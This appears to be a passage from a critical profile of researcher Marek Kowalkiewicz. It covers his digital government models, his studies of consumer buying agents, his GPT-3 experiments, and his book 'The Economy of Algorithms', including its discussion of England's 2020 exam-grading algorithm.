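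Kowalkiewicz and his QUT colleague Paula Dootson put similar ideas into a broader five-stage scheme in their 2019 report on the future of public services. *Government 5.0* (Kowalkiewicz and Dootson, 2020) summarises the report. In the scheme, a government first offers individual new services, then expands them with partners, then automates them to cut costs. In the fourth stage, departments connect their services and find new ways to deliver them. In the fifth, they organise services around a citizen's whole life, and government intervention becomes "an exception rather than the norm".

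The no-stop shop would fit in the last two stages, since it needs departments to share data and is meant to go unnoticed by citizens. Its model is more precise than Government 5.0, with three dimensions on which an observer can place a given service. Government 5.0 is based on its authors' experience with Australian agencies and illustrates its stages with examples, such as India's ombudsman for digital payments for the first stage. It is less useful for deciding whether a department has reached stage three or four.

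Kowalkiewicz and Dootson justified the scheme by saying that no accepted framework existed for judging how mature a digital public service is. This is a little surprising, because Kowalkiewicz's article with Scholta extended a series of existing models of electronic government. He may have meant that none of them was generally accepted.

### Government appointments and the Queensland AI Hub

Kowalkiewicz also gained appointments outside the university through the chair. His biographies, the main source for these appointments, give dates and titles more often than results.

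The taskforce on personalised transport had the clearest outcome. Kowalkiewicz was a member in 2016, when it advised the Queensland Government on rules for taxis and ride-sharing while Uber was challenging the old licensing system. New ride-sharing regulation followed. In 2018 two think tanks, Per Capita and the Institute of Public Affairs, included the decision, under the name "Legalising Uber", in their reviews of 20 government policies for the newDemocracy Foundation. According to the biographies, the foundation ranked it among the leading examples of evidence-based policy. The taskforce and the government share the credit, and his own part in the advice is not on record.

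He sat on the board of the State Library of Queensland from 2017 to 2023, and in 2019 he joined the Queensland Government's Ministerial ICT Advisory Council, which advises on information technology. Members of such bodies decide or advise collectively, so his membership is evidence of his standing with the state government but doesn't show that he was responsible for any particular decision. The biographies include no specific results from either body during his time there.

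In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kowalkiewicz co-founded the Queensland AI Hub with the state government, universities and companies. QUT was a partner in the hub, which aimed to improve the state's skills in artificial intelligence. Kowalkiewicz was one of many founders, although one biography calls it "his" hub. He served on its board of advisors until 2023.

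## How Kowalkiewicz came to write about algorithms and AI

Kowalkiewicz launched *The Economy of Algorithms* at the Queensland AI Hub in March 2024. He came to its subject through research on shopping.

### Retail 5.0

In March 2017 the chair held Retail 5.0, an evening event for retailers. Kowalkiewicz spoke alongside Paula Dootson, Michael Rosemann and Dan Beecham of the supermarket chain Woolworths, according to QUT Chair in Digital Economy (2017). In the National Retail Association's invitation, *Retail 5.0* (2017), PwC listed real-time delivery, highly personalised offers and "self-selling stores" as signs of what was coming, and asked what other industries could learn from retail.

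A report of the same name divided the history of retail into stages, and Pattinson (2019) posted summaries of it on the chair's website. One, *The evolution of retail*, describes the first stage, from farmers selling their own produce to the first department stores. Another, *How empowered consumers changed retail*, covers the latest stage, in which shoppers no longer accept whatever is on offer. They decide which of their preferences and buying plans to share, and retailers have to respond with new services. Kowalkiewicz and Dootson later reused the format and the number for Government 5.0.

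The shoppers in these summaries have more power, but they still do their own buying. By 2020, Kowalkiewicz was studying programs that could buy things for them.

### Software that shops

A consumer buying agent is a program that automates parts of buying, such as finding and comparing products. In *When Algorithms Go Shopping*, Weber, Kowalkiewicz and colleagues (2020) wrote about highly autonomous agents, which automate nearly the whole process, including the transaction, with very little human involvement. A website that lists flights by price automates the search but leaves the choice to the traveller. A program set to book any morning flight to Sydney under $150 would be highly autonomous.

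Weber and his co-authors studied 23 cases to describe the business models around these agents. They developed a taxonomy, a set of categories for comparing the cases, then classified each case and derived patterns from the results.

A taxonomy of this kind might record who pays for an agent and where it can shop. Suppose one company sells a fridge that can order from any grocer, while a supermarket gives away a fridge that can order only from that supermarket. The two fridges would differ in both categories. If several other cases also combined a free device with a single shop, that combination would be a pattern.

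Twenty-three cases are enough to show that companies have found several approaches to building a business on agents that buy things, but too few to show how common each approach is. Classifying the cases also doesn't establish which approaches make money, and this limitation matters more because the researchers offered the patterns to companies as strategic guidance.

In July 2020 the same five researchers presented a companion paper, *The Algorithmic Customer* (Weber, Kowalkiewicz and colleagues, 2020), at a conference on services. It sorts buying agents into nine classes by how complex the task is and how much of it the software automates.

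Kowalkiewicz also tried the idea himself. Cotton face masks kept selling out that year, so he used a program to watch the website of Bonds, an Australian clothing maker. According to QUT, the program checked every five minutes whether the message "sorry, sold out" had gone from the product page. Bonds had put the message inside the photo, so the program had to analyse the image instead of searching the text. When the company restocked with four million masks, Kowalkiewicz had eight in his shopping cart within five minutes.

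His doctoral research had also been about tracking one piece of content on a changing page. This time the program found the right content, but he missed a saving of about $20 because Bonds had added a separate page for packs of three, which the program wasn't monitoring. He pointed out that the same oversight could be expensive in an order for several hundred masks.

He called sales of this kind "business-to-algorithm-to-consumer", or B2A2C, in which the algorithm more or less becomes the customer and the human supervises. He said flights bought through price comparison sites were almost certainly B2A2C too. That makes the category very broad, since travellers on those sites usually make the final choice themselves. He acknowledged that only one in 20 users of smart assistants used them for shopping.

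### GPT-3 in the pub

Kowalkiewicz teaches a two-day course on innovation at QUT. The first day usually ends in a pub, where participants take turns solving a business problem on the spot with a technique from the course. One technique is to copy another organisation. Asked how Australia Post would run the university, someone might suggest opening an office in every suburb.

In *Sterowani algorytmami*, the updated Polish edition of his book, Kowalkiewicz (2025) describes taking a laptop along in 2021, soon after he gained access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predated ChatGPT. He typed in a problem and an answer from an earlier round to show the model what he wanted, then added a new problem and left the answer blank.

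The problem was how to make sumo wrestling more attractive. The student on the podium suggested that the wrestlers fight on a moving mat. GPT-3's answer was to give the spectators gloves so they could fight too. Both answers got a laugh, and Kowalkiewicz thought they were about equally inventive.

He then tells his readers that the machine did better on a creativity test than half their employees would. A few answers from one evening can't support that claim. He chose which ones to print, and he doesn't describe any scoring by people who didn't know where each answer came from.

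He also paid ten cents to have GPT-3 write a paragraph for the book. The paragraph stated that OpenAI had signed agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kowalkiewicz knew about the ties to Microsoft, but he found no evidence of a deal with Amazon and doubted there was one with Google, a direct competitor. He printed the paragraph unchanged and explained the errors later in the chapter.

The book's next experiment began in March 2023, when the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to turn $100 into as much money as possible by legal means, and promised to carry out its instructions. Other people copied him under the hashtag #HustleGPT. After a week they had listed 145 ventures, of which 20 had taken in at least a dollar. After 60 days there were 275 ventures, and 23 were earning money.

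The number of ventures had nearly doubled, but only three more had any income. By 2025 the hashtag had disappeared. Kowalkiewicz explains that companies now use AI for business ideas so routinely that nobody needs the hashtag. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the ventures failed.

### Three economies

Bristol University Press (2024), the British publisher, summarises the book's history of the economy in three stages. The 20th century had an economy of corporations. In the first two decades of the 21st, the internet made possible an economy of people, also known as the digital economy. An economy of algorithms is now taking shape.

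The steps overlap a good deal. In *What algorithms can do*, a review for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Datta (2024) illustrates the reach of algorithms with a Swedish YouTuber whose audience of over 100 million is about ten times the population of Sweden. The YouTuber is an individual whose audience depends on an algorithm owned by a corporation.

The third economy is new in that algorithms have agency. Kowalkiewicz explains the word in *The Economy of Algorithms* by comparing tax software with a tax agent. The software is a tool people use to file their own returns, whereas an agent files for them. NASA's Perseverance rover is an agent in this sense because it makes some decisions on Mars by itself, although it receives directions from Earth.

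Many such systems are also hard to understand. Kowalkiewicz spent years researching and building recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or films, and he still can't explain every song that a smart speaker picks. He worries that people are impressed by what algorithms can do and let them make decisions, and that the consequences surprise everyone because few people know how the algorithms work.

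Agency here means only acting without supervision. A rover can do that without being answerable for its mistakes, so whoever let it decide is still responsible. The book's first case, the English exam grades of 2020, shows why this matters.

### The English exam grades

Kowalkiewicz writes that he was watching students protest in London on 16 August 2020 when he realised that algorithms had become more than instructions for computers. He was already interested in algorithms that act for people, having presented *The Algorithmic Customer* the month before. Unlike people who use an algorithm to buy things for them, the students had not chosen the algorithm they were protesting against.

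The pandemic had stopped students from sitting their final exams, which decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, calculated the missing grades with an algorithm. In Kowalkiewicz's account, it used the grades teachers predicted, each student's rank within the school, the school's grades from the previous three years and earlier exam results in the subject. Where 15 or fewer students took a subject, only the teachers' predictions counted.

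If a school has 30 maths students and nobody there has earned an A in the past three years, its best student can't get one, whatever the teacher predicts. At a school with ten maths students, a student whose teacher predicts an A gets one, even if the prediction is generous. The small schools were typically private.

Nearly 36% of results were one grade below the teachers' predictions and 3% were two grades below. About 15,000 students lost their places at their first-choice universities. The day after the protest, Ofqual agreed to give all students the grades their teachers had predicted. Students in large and small classes were then treated alike, but the decision also accepted the generous predictions that Ofqual had tried to hold down.

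Kowalkiewicz concludes that organisations often hand too much power to an imperfect algorithm. The Ofqual case is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence for his claim about understanding, because he explains the algorithm in a single paragraph and the harm came from a rule that Ofqual deliberately chose to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

*#FuckTheAlgorithm* (Benjamin, 2022), an academic paper about the same protests, takes its title from the students' chant and analyses the chant as resistance to power. That approach fits the case better, because the students needed a way to overturn the grades more than a lesson in how the algorithm worked.

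### A coffee machine that orders its own beans

The helpful algorithms in the book are the "digital minions", autonomous programs that take over the dull and repetitive jobs people tend to avoid. At the launch, Kowalkiewicz told QUT that one day soon he would no longer have to shop for coffee beans. His machine would detect when they were running low and order more, and a drone would deliver them.

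The ordering is simple. If a household uses 50 grams of beans a day and delivery takes three days, the machine has to order when 150 grams are left, or a little earlier to allow for visitors. It can estimate what is left from the number of cups it has made. A mistake would leave the owner without coffee for a morning or with one bag too many.

Choosing what to buy is harder. A machine that always reorders the same bag will miss a cheaper pack, as the mask program did. The manufacturer may also have an interest in what the machine buys, and an owner who never sees the alternatives may not notice if it steers the choice. Datta asks what happens if a smart fridge can buy only one brand or use only one shop, and notes that Amazon and Google have paid fines over algorithms that steered customers towards their own products.

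Still, the owner can switch the ordering off, whereas the students in England could not opt out of their grades. The no-stop shop is between the two, because it also acts without a request but can give people a right to opt out.

### Rules, optimism and AI literacy

The last part of the book sets out nine rules in three chapters: "Be the Minion Master", "Be Relentlessly Curious" and "Be Boldly Optimistic". As an example of staying in charge, Kowalkiewicz told QUT that his watch recommends a morning run based on how he slept, and that he would "probably be dead from exhaustion" if he did every run it suggested.

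Kowalkiewicz also sides with workers who use minions. Datta retells the story of a software engineer who automated his job and played games at work for six years, getting good reviews, until the company found out and sacked him. Kowalkiewicz thinks the engineer deserved a promotion. An IT employee at a hotel chain who did much the same was promoted for saving the company millions. The two cases leave open whether the time a minion saves belongs to the worker or the employer.

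Kowalkiewicz told QUT that he was "an optimist by nature" and not scared of AI. He is more guarded in the book, where he calls himself neither a "tech evangelist" nor a "tech alarmist" and admits that his idea of a balanced picture may differ from the reader's. His cases include algorithms that wrongly denied people social security and others that lost investors enormous sums through simple programming errors.

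His optimism depends on people learning how algorithms work, which he calls AI literacy. He wants it for everyone "from school students to senior citizens", so that they neither believe everything an algorithm produces nor avoid AI where it could help them. He hoped every teacher would read the book.

That is sensible advice for someone choosing a smart speaker. But Kowalkiewicz also writes that understanding this new economy is the only way for people to keep their agency. The students in London kept theirs by protesting until Ofqual gave in. Literacy may have helped them see what was wrong with their grades, but it would not have let an individual student refuse the result.

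### Reviews, awards and a ranking

Datta found the book entertaining and well written, and thought it was right to ask more questions than it could answer. Datta had one reservation, suspecting that the nine rules, apart from the advice to stay curious, might have to change. Datta also mentioned that Kowalkiewicz, as a first-time author, made an algorithm for himself. He read the acknowledgements in books he liked, worked out what their authors had done and turned it into a writing routine.

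Academic journals seem to have given the book little attention, which is not unusual for a book aimed at general readers. Bristol University Press prints praise from the AI researcher Toby Walsh and from people at Apple, Adobe and Siemens, but publishers select such endorsements to sell books.

The book won the technology category of the 2024 Australian Business Book Awards, according to Kowalkiewicz's speaker pages for the cybersecurity conference AUSCERT2025 and for SXSW London. The overall prize went to *Leading Wellbeing*.

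The same speaker pages mention his place in a ranking by Thinkers360, a website that lists business experts. According to QUT and his publisher, it named him one of its Top 100 Global Thought Leaders in Artificial Intelligence in 2023. None of these pages gives his position within the hundred or explains how Thinkers360 chose the list. The ranking is some evidence of his public profile, but it doesn't measure his research, and it came too early to reflect the book's reception.

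### Newsletter, Polish edition and podcast

Kowalkiewicz writes a free weekly newsletter with the same title as his book, *The Economy of Algorithms*. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter lists 88 issues and includes his description of himself as a "techno-optimist", without the qualifications he gives in the book. His stories are still often about failures. One issue opens with thousands of people whose $2,000 smart beds overheated at three in the morning and gave them no way to override the controls.

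In September 2024 he published an article in Harvard Business Review with Kenny and Oosthuizen about chief executives who use generative AI for strategic planning. Managers are also the main audience of the 2025 Polish edition, which has many more business examples than the English one. A human translated the text, and then Kowalkiewicz and the translator revised every chapter with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

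In the Polish introduction, he describes algorithms as possible partners in decisions and says the choice is between a wise partnership and blind faith. He predicts that companies that learn to work with algorithms will dominate their industries, while the rest will protest outside ministries and wonder what went wrong. The allusion to the London protest is odd, because the students had a good case and won.

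By April 2026 he was urging executives to treat AI as an economic agent that creates value and makes decisions. *When AI algorithms become economic agents*, a podcast summary by the energy technology company Schneider Electric, reports his view that a firm's next competitor might be a swarm of small businesses or AI agents. He also discussed why companies struggle to measure the return on AI even though its output keeps getting cheaper, and argued that quality, trust and validation have become the expensive parts. His GPT-3 paragraph, for example, cost ten cents to produce, but someone who knew the industry had to find the mistakes.

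Buying agents have also advanced considerably since the mask program. Google, Amazon and Walmart now deploy agents that can complete purchases without human oversight, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*. However, consumers seem to want to decide how much of their shopping to hand over to agents, University at Buffalo (2026) reported in May.
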